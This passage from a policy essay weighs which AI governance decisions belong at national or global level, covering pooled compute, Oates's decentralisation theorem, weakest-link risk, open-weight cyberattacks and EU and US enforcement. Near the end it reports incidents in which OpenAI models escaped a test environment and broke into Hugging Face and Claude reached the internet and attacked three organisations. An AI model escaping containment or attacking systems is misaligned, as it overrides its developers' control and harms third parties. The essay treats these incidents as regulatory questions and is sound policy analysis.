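At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an Nvidia H100, the 10,000 to 100,000 chips needed to train a frontier model would cost between $310 million and $3.1 billion. Ten governments splitting that cost equally would each pay between $31 million and $310 million, plus their share of buildings, electricity and staff. Canada or South Korea could afford that, but Togo would find even $31 million difficult.

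Even with enough money, the pool would still depend on chips that American companies design and that the US government can stop them from exporting. It would also have to compete with richer companies for researchers and replace its model often, since frontier models are soon out of date.

The members would also have to trust whichever state housed the computers. If the data centre were in Canada, the Canadian government could issue an order like the one Lutnick sent to Anthropic. Each member could guard against this by keeping its own copy of the model, but each extra copy would make a leak more likely.

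A cheaper option is to adapt open-weight models and pool only the testing and hosting. Guterres praised China's open-source models for making AI more accessible. No government can recall a model that others have already downloaded, which protects users from sudden orders but also makes it impossible to recall a dangerous model.

Subsidiarity favours pooling where it works, because a group of ten states is a lower level than the whole world. Successful pooling would weaken the case for a global body to guarantee its members' access, but it would not help states too poor to join. A pool that trained its own frontier models would also add a competitor to the race that supporters of direct control want to stop.

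### Whether including everybody makes the rules weak

Critics of universal membership say that the more governments have to agree, the less they will agree on. If ten governments each had an independent 99 per cent chance of accepting a strict safety rule, the chance that all ten would accept it would be about 90 per cent. With 193 governments, the number of UN members, that chance would fall to about 14 per cent. Drafters who want every government to sign therefore have a strong reason to remove any provision that one of them dislikes.

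The Geneva meeting fits this pattern, since 163 delegations produced no binding rule. But small groups have not done much better. Only six states signed the Paris Call at its launch, and it has no penalties or inspections. WAICO's founders left out most of the West and still gave the organisation no power to inspect. In each case, governments seem to have been unwilling to bind themselves, regardless of how many took part. Majority voting would also make a large membership less of an obstacle, though a state that lost a vote might ignore the result or leave.

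Supporters of universal membership reply that a strict rule achieves little if most countries don't see it as their own. If a few rich states wrote a standard and refused to trade with countries that didn't meet it, those countries would have reason to look for ways around it. Governments that had helped write the rule would find it easier to defend at home, and they would contribute local knowledge that the rich states lack.

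The cosmopolitan democrats' moral argument also applies here, because people's claim to share in decisions that affect them does not depend on whether their country can build a frontier model. The argument is weaker when governments speak for people who cannot vote them out. Belarus and Myanmar are founding members of WAICO, but a seat for their rulers does little for their citizens. Giving every nation a seat, as Guterres demands, would therefore not necessarily give everyone a share in the decisions.

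The objection is strongest for rules on extreme dangers. A rule to stop models from helping people make pathogens has to be strict, and it needs agreement from the states that host the developers more than it needs agreement from all 193 UN members. Universal membership matters more for decisions about access, training and notice, where states without developers have the most to lose.

The two groups of states could also make a bargain, as governments did in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up the bomb. States without frontier developers would accept strict rules on dangerous models and help enforce them. In return, states that host developers would guarantee them access to safe models and trained evaluators, and advance notice of any restriction. But the United States and China would have to accept limits on their freedom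 to cut customers off. WAICO's agreement does not list such a guarantee among its functions, and Anthropic's promises in June would not stop Washington from issuing the same order again.

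## Which AI decisions a single state cannot handle alone

A government can decide for itself how its schools, hospitals and police use AI, because most of the effects stay inside its borders. It cannot by itself stop criminals abroad from misusing a model that a foreign company has released. Hardly anyone disputes either point. People disagree about how many decisions resemble the second case and whether a global body would handle them better.

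*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) sorts nine areas of AI policy by four factors that give states a reason to act together: harm may cross borders, companies may move to escape a rule (regulatory arbitrage), some governments may lack the capacity to govern AI, and national systems may need to work with one another. The paper finds strong benefits from international action on model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management, oversight of companies that rent out computing power, and methods of showing where a piece of content came from. It finds lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias reduction.

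The four factors do not count equally under subsidiarity. Cross-border harm and arbitrage are reasons to think national action is insufficient, but a state that lacks capacity may need only help, and can then keep making the decision itself. The factors also leave out how much a common rule would burden the states that dislike it, which economists have a simple way to estimate.

### Oates's decentralisation theorem

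The American economist Wallace Oates stated the decentralisation theorem in 1972. He compared a central government that provides the same level of a public service everywhere with local governments that each choose their own level. If the central government cannot provide the service more cheaply, and no local choice affects people elsewhere, local provision leaves people at least as well off. It usually leaves them better off if people in different places want different levels of the service.

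Suppose two states rate the strictness of AI rules on a scale from 0 to 10, and one wants 2 while the other wants 8. Each state's loss is the square of the distance between the rule it gets and the rule it wants, so a large mismatch hurts much more than a small one. If each state sets its own rule, neither loses anything from mismatch. The best uniform rule is 5, which gives each state a loss of 9, or 18 in total. A uniform rule of 4 would give losses of 4 and 16, or 20 in total. The uniform rule of 5 is therefore better than separate rules only if it prevents spillover losses of more than 18.

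The loss from a uniform rule depends heavily on how far apart the two states' wishes are. If the states wanted 4 and 6, a uniform rule at 5 would cause a loss of only 2. Nearly every government wants to stop people from making pathogens, so a common rule on that would cause little loss. Governments disagree much more about whether a chatbot may joke about a prophet, and the spillovers from such jokes are small.

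A minimum standard costs less than a uniform rule. With a minimum of 5, the stricter state can keep its rule at 8 and lose nothing, so the total cost falls from 18 to 9. This favours the second view's minimum standards over a single world rulebook. But if developers used the minimum to pressure the stricter state into lowering its rule to 5, the cost would return to 18.

Governments' goals for AI may be more alike than their laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost every jurisdiction it covered addressed the same four functions in similar terms. The jurisdictions differed in nearly everything else. South Korea uses one broad statute, Britain and Australia spread their rules over many weaker instruments, and Taiwan has binding rules only for particular sectors. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy institute at Cambridge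 University, argues that different institutions can reach similar outcomes. To reduce bias, for example, the European Union relies on legal compliance, while the Association of Southeast Asian Nations uses voluntary standards and notices to users.

If that is right, states could agree on a result and keep their own ways of reaching it, as they do under a European directive. However, two governments may address the same subject and still want very different levels of strictness. Showing that a voluntary standard works as well as a law would require evidence on results, such as how often hiring software rejects qualified women under each.

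The theorem also assumes that the centre treats everyone alike. A global body could instead set different requirements for different states. This would reduce the disadvantages of central control if the body knew what each state needed and did not favour its strongest members.

*Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that larger spillovers can weaken the case for a central decision when local governments would spend more on a public good than the centre would. Suppose Britain and Japan each paid for more safety research than a world agency would, and published all of it. The more useful their findings were to other countries, the more everyone would gain from leaving the funding decisions to the two governments. This reasoning applies to spillovers that help people, not to harmful ones such as those from a leaked model.

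### Weakest-link problems

In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends heavily on the least careful participant. The usual example is a sea wall around an island, where water comes in at the lowest section however high the neighbours build theirs.

Suppose ten states each have a 2 per cent chance a year of causing an AI disaster that would harm all ten. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. A state that removed its own risk entirely would still face about a 17 per cent chance of a disaster caused by the other nine, so national action would not be enough to protect it.

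If all ten states each cut their risk to 0.2 per cent, the total falls to about 2 per cent. If nine do so and one stays at 2 per cent, the total is about 3.7 per cent, and more than half of it comes from that one state. The nine still get most of the benefit, so they have good reason to act without waiting for the tenth. After that they can achieve little more by themselves, because even if they cut their own risk to zero, the tenth state's 2 per cent would remain.

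Strict rules in the other states may also drive risky developers to the careless one. If they raised its yearly risk from 2 to 10 per cent, the total would climb back to nearly 12 per cent.

Whether developers would move depends partly on what governments do next. *AI regulation*, an article on competition and arbitrage, models this as a three-step game. First, a government decides whether to regulate conduct it thinks harms its citizens. Companies then either adapt their products or try to evade the rule, depending on how much it disrupts their business. Finally, the government either tolerates some evasion or extends its regulation across borders.

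A state with a large market can, without any treaty, require foreign companies to follow its rules if they want to sell there. This is an option between national and global authority, but it gives the state little leverage over a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, since that developer may have no local sales to lose.

### The two tests applied to twelve decisions

The insufficiency test and the added-value test give different results for different AI decisions. Model weights, which appear in two of the rows, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

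| Decision | Is national action insufficient? | Would a global body do better? | Result | The four views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for catastrophic capabilities | For most states, which lack testers or access to models | Yes, at agreeing methods and sharing results | States test, using common methods | Accepted for common methods; disputed for a binding standard |
| Security of model weights | Yes, because one theft can endanger every state | Yes, at setting a minimum; its own inspectors might cause leaks | Global minimum, national inspectors | Disputed |
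| Release of open weights | Yes for the most dangerous models, because nobody can recall the copies | Only if the main developers' home states take part | Global limit for the most dangerous models, national choice for the rest | Disputed |
| Incident alerts | Yes, because no state sees every incident | Yes, because one channel is cheaper than hundreds | Shared global channel | Accepted, if the channel carries no power to give orders |
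| Chip controls | Not for states that control production; yes for a worldwide limit on training | Only if it can verify the limit | Producer states, unless governments agree on a worldwide limit | Disputed |
| Liability | Only for harm across borders | Yes, at settling which courts decide | National courts, with a treaty on foreign claims | Accepted for domestic harm; disputed for foreign claims |
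| Medical and transport uses | No | Only by sharing evidence and technical standards | National or local | Accepted |
| Policing | No, unless a government abuses its own people | Only by supervising human rights | National or local, within human rights law | Accepted |
| Hiring | No | Only by sharing tests for bias | National or local | Accepted |
| Speech | Rarely, as with foreign propaganda | No, because governments want very different rules | National | Accepted |
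| Schooling | No | Only by helping weaker states | National or local | Accepted |
| Military use | Yes, because each rival fears falling behind | Only with verification that rivals trust | Arms control among military powers | Disputed |

"Accepted" means that none of the four views requires a different result, although some of their supporters want more. Huang, for example, wants a global organisation to set binding standards on algorithmic accountability, which could cover hiring and policing.

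Incident alerts are the only issue on which all four views accept a worldwide arrangement with few reservations. Even the US government, which rejects global governance, has agreed to set up an incident channel with China. The sender gives up little by issuing a warning, and the receiver remains free to decide what to do.

Testing is harder to assign to either nations or a global body because states differ so much in ability. Britain can do a great deal of testing alone. Its AI Security Institute built a series of simulated networks for models to attack, and two models recently solved the hardest one, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. On 1 December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risks. Togo can use this warning even though it could not have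 built the test.

The remaining dispute is whether common tests should be binding. Ball argues that the United States should focus on governance at home and design it so that other countries can adopt it later. He expects only narrow opportunities for international agreement, and thinks a country with working institutions is most likely to use them. This approach seems sensible for testing methods, because a test that has worked in one country is easier to recommend to another. But it leaves open what happens when a country with a dangerous model declines to use the test.

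A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so the company or state with the weakest security matters most. But inspectors who check a company's defences learn how to get past them. These are reasons for a global body to write the minimum standard and leave inspections to national staff, as Trager and colleagues propose for licensing. Some would object to making the standard binding and would rather have allies share advice.

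Whether chip controls need a global body depends on their aim. To keep advanced chips from a rival, the few states that control production can act together under their own export laws. This may be one reason Dennis and colleagues found lower or mixed benefits from internationalising chip distribution. If the aim is to halt superintelligence, as the third view proposes, somebody has to track chips in every country, and the producers' export laws are not enough.

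Most lawsuits over AI will concern a company and a victim in the same country, which a national court can handle. Harm across borders is much harder to resolve. Suppose a Kenyan bank loses money to an AI agent that uses a Chinese model, runs on rented computers in Ireland and takes orders from an unknown person. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that scholars have given too little attention to who is responsible and who should pay in such cases, and that AI supply chains will make them more frequent and more severe. The bank needs countries to agree on which national court will hear its claim and to promise to enforce the judgment, but this does not require a world court.

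Military AI easily meets the insufficiency test, but the added-value test is very hard to meet. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) argues that states with looser rules might gain a competitive edge in developing autonomous weapons, which could push every state to loosen its rules. By 2023, negotiators under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had struggled even to agree on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. The IAIO proposal and China's WAICO both exclude military systems. A halt to superintelligence would have to include them, because governments could otherwise move the forbidden work into their armed forces.

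### Attacks with downloadable models

Cyberattacks provide the clearest recent evidence of spillovers. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC reported on 24 November 2026 "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers used tools, built for authorised security testing, that let AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. They combined these tools with cheap open models, or with access to closed models that resellers had obtained illegally.

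The most prominent of the tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), citing public reports, attributes that attack to a Chinese open-source tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. South Korea's government had no say in the release of the tool or the model.

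These attacks show that harm crosses borders, but they are weaker evidence that states cannot defend themselves. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The tools also create conspicuous network activity, so defenders can detect them fairly easily for now. A government can require its banks to fix known flaws without the agreement of other countries.

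AI helps defenders too. Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had noted that the Linux project alone fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of such flaws, but David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term. The balance may take much longer to improve in poorer countries, which have fewer people to install the fixes.

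The situation would change if downloadable models could find new security weaknesses and build attacks on them. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could do this about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee also says that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committee is campaigning against Chinese AI, and the American developer competes with Zhipu, so both had an interest in an alarming result.

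In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. They conclude that once a developer releases weights, the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly". The paper had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people at Chinese and American developers.

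If that estimate holds, a country that keeps a dangerous model off the market gains 3 to 12 months before someone elsewhere publishes a similar one. Defenders can use that time to fix their software, but national action cannot permanently keep the model's capabilities from criminals. This is strong evidence that national action is not enough for the most dangerous models.

A global limit on open-weight releases could fail the added-value test if China did not accept it. The American standards agency NIST identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations yet released. A limit without China would therefore have missed the model for which it was most needed.

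### American companies and Chinese models

Decisions made abroad about AI also affect people through the businesses they use. Two US House committees investigated American companies that use Chinese open-weight models and published their findings on 20 November 2026. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses such models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between its assistant and guests or hosts. It also uses them to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.

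The companies chose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use Chinese AI. Engineers can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product, so customers may not know where it came from.

The committees found a good deal of dependence but less direct harm. They accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model it had built into a larger system. New Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. It could not take back the copies companies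 already have, but those would gradually fall behind newer models. American companies would then face a milder version of what Anthropic's foreign customers faced last June.

The United States can manage much of its response to Chinese open-weight AI alone. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the committees' 12 recommendations, including building American open-weight models, requiring products to disclose which AI they contain, and keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. None of these needs a global body. A small country has the same right to ban a foreign model from its power grid, but it may have no domestic model to use instead.

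### Whether one country can slow development alone

The third view depends on the claim that no country can make AI development safe by slowing down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar claim, that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Their statement is good evidence of how the pressure feels inside the industry, but it does not measure how much one country would achieve by slowing down.

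On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In December, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thought the true figure was slightly higher. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours an international slowdown.

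This forecast shows that one company's brief pause achieves little, but not that foreign rivals would cancel out a serious American pause. So little time is lost partly because Anthropic is continuing its research during the delay. The delay also does not apply to Anthropic's American competitors, whereas Congress could impose a pause on all of them.

Amodei has proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. If such a rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, Lifland's model predicts that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

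A government acting alone might gain a few months for safety work. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. People who think a few months would be enough see much less need for a treaty. This disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is, so better knowledge of international politics would not resolve it.

### Decisions with mainly local effects

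Many AI decisions have none of these features. For example, an American state could run a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the system's decisions after it makes them, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

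If the system makes mistakes, patients in that state will suffer most of them, and its officials can tighten the rules. Other states can wait and see how it performs. A world agency would have no obvious advantage in choosing between 100 supervised patients and 200.

A global body could still help by collecting evidence from national pilots. Suppose a medical AI system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200. A pilot with 500 patients has about a 92 per cent chance of revealing it. But if the mistake affects one patient in 10,000, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. If twenty pilots of that size shared their records, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding it. Each state could then decide for itself what to do about the mistake.

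Decisions about driverless cars are similar. Suppose several cars from one company enter a stretch of California freeway closed for construction, and one tries to get around highway patrol cars that are holding back traffic. State officials would know which roads were affected, so they could respond to the particular fault by barring the company's cars from freeways and letting them keep operating on city streets. A total ban might lead to more deaths if the cars crash less often than human drivers do.

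Such an order could have effects outside California if the company then paused its freeway rides across the United States. But that would be the company's choice, and other states could still decide differently. Cars that cross borders do need some common rules. Tallberg and colleagues mention that governments amended the 1968 Vienna road traffic convention in 2015 to cover automated driving. A treaty can set such rules without deciding which Los Angeles freeways are safe for driverless cars.

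Both cases involve decisions below the national level, where subsidiarity would put them if American states are competent to make them. Both cases also assume a rich country with experienced regulators. A health ministry with two pharmacists and no software engineers might reach a worse decision about the same prescribing system. Under the duty to help, its lack of expertise is a reason to lend the ministry engineers.

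National governments can also fail badly at local decisions. Tallberg and colleagues describe Robodebt, an Australian system for finding mistaken welfare payments, which wrongly issued 400,000 debts that the government had to cancel. In the Netherlands, an algorithm's errors led to mistaken demands that tens of thousands of families repay child benefits, pushing them into poverty. Bad decisions alone do not meet the insufficiency test, and both countries had the means to correct theirs. The Dutch government had to resign over its mistake. A global agency would probably not have learned about the Dutch families sooner than Dutch officials could have.

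That defence does not work when a government uses AI to persecute its own citizens, because there may be nobody inside the country who can correct it. The table therefore lists policing as a national or local decision only within the limits of human rights law, and an international court or monitor may have a role even when the effects stay inside one country.

### What would settle the disputed decisions

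Most of the disputes depend on the size of the cross-border risk, and combining Oates's costs with the weakest-link arithmetic shows why. Suppose five of the ten states want strictness 2 and five want 8, so a uniform rule at 5 costs 90 units a year, and the rule cuts each state's yearly chance of causing a disaster from 2 to 0.2 per cent. The chance that at least one state causes a disaster in a given year then falls by about 16 percentage points, so the rule is worthwhile if a disaster would cost more than about 550 units. If the true chances are a hundred times smaller, the disaster would have to cost more than about 50,000 units.

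Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth. People who think AI could kill everyone will say that the loss is large enough in either case. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would accept a halt if the chance of extinction were 10 per cent. Critics can answer that a large enough imagined disaster would justify almost any transfer of power, so somebody has to show that the chance is more than negligible.

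Better evidence is possible for some of the risks of releasing open weights. Investigators could record which model an attacker used and judge whether the attack would have succeeded without it. Researchers can also run uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves a would-be attacker's abilities. If defenders could still prevent nearly all AI-assisted attacks with ordinary precautions in two years, the case for a global limit on releases would be much weaker, at least for cyberattacks. A model that reliably helped beginners make a pathogen would greatly strengthen the case, because a software update cannot protect people from infection.

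National regulators with common methods may be enough to handle testing and the security of model weights if developers stay put when one country tightens its rules and independent institutes reach the same verdict on the same model. It would help to know whether both conditions hold. Chip controls and military use depend more on whether inspectors can verify compliance. Governments could test this for chips by hiding small groups of them and asking inspectors to find them, which would show more about what a global body could achieve than debating its charter.

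Some of the evidence may arrive too late to be useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under subsidiarity, the burden of proof normally falls on the higher level, so doubtful cases stay with the lower one. That default is reasonable when a mistake is local and reversible, as with an acne prescription. It is much less reasonable for the release of a dangerous model, because a government cannot undo the release if it turns out to be wrong.

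## How the European Union and the United States divide AI authority between levels

The European Union and the United States both divide authority over AI between a higher and a lower level of government, so their experience is the closest thing to a test of subsidiarity in AI regulation. The Union passed a law for all its members before most of them had their own rules, then left much of the enforcement to national authorities. In the United States, three states passed laws on frontier models while Congress failed to agree on a federal one.

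### The Commission's reasons for a Union law

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it had to justify Union action under the two tests of Article 5(3). In its explanatory memorandum, it argued that national action would be insufficient because AI can be part of any product or service that moves freely around the single market. It also warned that the emerging patchwork of national rules would hinder trade and protect people unevenly. It argued that Union action would add value because one law would give companies the same conditions across the Union and help the Union shape global rules.

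Few member states had AI laws in 2021, so the patchwork of national laws was mostly a forecast. The Commission was asking governments to accept that their future laws would diverge too much, without first giving them a chance to write those laws.

The case for regulating AI at Union level also depended on the wording of the aim. The AI Act rests mainly on a treaty article that lets the Union harmonise national laws to make the single market work. If the aim is one set of rules for one market, 27 governments acting separately can hardly achieve it, however good their individual rules are. A global body could not use this argument, because states have never agreed to create a single world market.

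### Who supervises what

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work. National authorities supervise most AI systems, which are products often built on top of such models.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, moved some of this work upwards and postponed much of the rest. The division is now as follows:

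| Subject | Supervisor | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Systems that a model's developer, or a company in the same group, builds on that model | AI Office, with exceptions | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
| AI in the largest online platforms and search engines | AI Office | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
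| Other high-risk systems, such as most hiring tools | National authorities | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | National authorities, in most cases | August 2028 |
| Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | Each state, outside the Act | Not applicable |

The exceptions in the second row keep several sensitive fields with national authorities, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They also cover some systems that police forces, border agencies and banks provide themselves.

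The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever they are based. Whether the Act covers a particular use of the model depends partly on who uses it. The Act applies if a French bank adapts an American model to assess loans, but only French law applies if a French intelligence agency adapts the same model solely to choose surveillance targets.

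### One hiring tool at both levels

Selecta, an imaginary Spanish company, builds a tool that ranks job applications with an American developer's language model. A Polish retailer buys the tool.

The AI Office supervises the American developer, which must give companies like Selecta enough documentation to use the model properly. If the model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk. Spanish officials supervise Selecta, because the Act classes AI that filters job applicants as high-risk. Selecta will have to examine its data for bias, keep records and design the tool so that a person can overrule it. Polish officials supervise the retailer, which will have to follow Selecta's instructions and put a competent person in charge of the tool.

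Now suppose the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, and the investigators suspect the fault is in the model. National authorities have no power over the model itself. If they cannot get the information they need from its developer, they can ask the AI Office to enforce access.

But if the American developer sells its own hiring tool, the AI Office supervises both the model and the tool, while Polish officials still supervise the retailer. A Polish authority with good reason to suspect the developer can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The Office must notify the Polish authority before taking the tool off the Polish market.

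Two nearly identical tools can therefore have different supervisors, depending on who made them. This division is sensible because a large developer sells the same tool in every member state, and one investigation is cheaper than 27. But a rejected applicant in Gdańsk may wait four months to learn whether anyone will investigate, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

A public employer, such as a Polish city council, would also have to assess the tool's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office has drafted a form for this assessment, and that users will send the results to their national authority. The Office can write one good form for everybody, while local officials are better placed to judge the answers.

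None of the high-risk duties in this example applies before 2 December 2027. A tool lawfully on the market by then can stay there without meeting them unless its maker significantly changes the design. Selecta therefore has a reason to launch early and put off improvements. In the meantime, applicants can rely on national equality law, which already forbids sex discrimination in hiring.

### Late national authorities

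The member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and tell the Commission which one would be the single contact point. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had reported a contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Some of the others may have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission.

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems, which would otherwise have begun to apply on 2 August. The delay is 16 months for systems such as hiring tools and a year for AI in regulated products. Parliament approved the omnibus in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). It appeared in the Union's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI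 has been published*, 2026).

The reasons the European Parliament and Council gave for the delay included national authorities that were set up late, as well as late technical standards and official guidance. European bodies were mainly responsible for preparing the standards and guidance, so the delay is evidence against both the national and European levels. It shows little about whether a Spanish or Polish authority can supervise a hiring tool well, because neither has yet had to enforce the high-risk rules.

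Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and mainly give Brussels more time. In her view, the underlying problem is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. If she is right, member states may struggle in 2027 for the same reasons as in 2025, but the extra time could help if the problem was mostly a shortage of staff and standards.

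The omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive authority over more systems, replacing national authorities in those cases. Lawmakers justified this by the reach of those systems and the need for coherence, not by member states' failure to meet their deadline. National authorities keep authority over the remaining systems and get more time, guidance and common templates.

### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

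The AI Office gained its full powers over model developers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict access to them, and developers can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The omnibus calls for adequate resources without setting a number.

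On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes this as a change from a very cooperative approach during the previous year. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

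It soon faced a harder case. In July, before the powers took effect, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the Union had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

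The EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected the Union, and what the companies had changed. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Office had not announced a fine against either company.

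It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and both happened during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers have disputed this. If the lawyers are right, the Union's regulator has strong powers over models on sale but much weaker ones before release, when developers know least about what a model can do.

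National authorities would probably have done worse on their own. A small state would struggle to hire people who can evaluate a frontier model, and an American developer would have to answer the same questions from up to 27 governments. Nobody has tested this, because the Act gave the job to the Commission from the start. Europe has shown that a higher level of government can get answers from foreign developers within a few months, but it has not yet used those answers to change how a developer behaves.

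In an open letter that Uuk summarises, a group of European organisations and researchers urged European leaders to follow the Commission's requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The Office would need its own ways to check those declarations, and 36 people may not be enough to do this.

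### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the European Act presumes systemic risk. Its heaviest duties fall on developers whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million.

These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

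New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same computation and revenue thresholds. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits.

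The American fines are much smaller than the European ones. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, a European fine of 3 per cent would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Such a company could treat a Californian fine as a minor expense. Publicity may matter more, because a developer that breaks its own published framework gives journalists, investors and opposing lawyers something to use against it.

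SB 53 covers the use of models inside the companies that develop them, which the European law may not. Developers have to assess the catastrophic risks of this use and send the state summaries of their assessments. But California counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face might therefore not have qualified, unless it met another part of the definition, such as the one on models that deceive their developers.

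California was able to act largely because leading developers are based there. A similar law in Wyoming would have much less effect unless developers feared losing customers there. People elsewhere benefit from California's law too, since a regulator in Kenya can read the same published frameworks as one in Sacramento.

State action on transparency seems fairly sufficient so far, though SB 53 is less than a year old and the other two laws have not taken effect. States are much less able to deal with national security. They cannot control exports or give their staff access to classified information about attacks. When the federal government stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, it used powers that no state has.

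### Federal attempts to displace state laws

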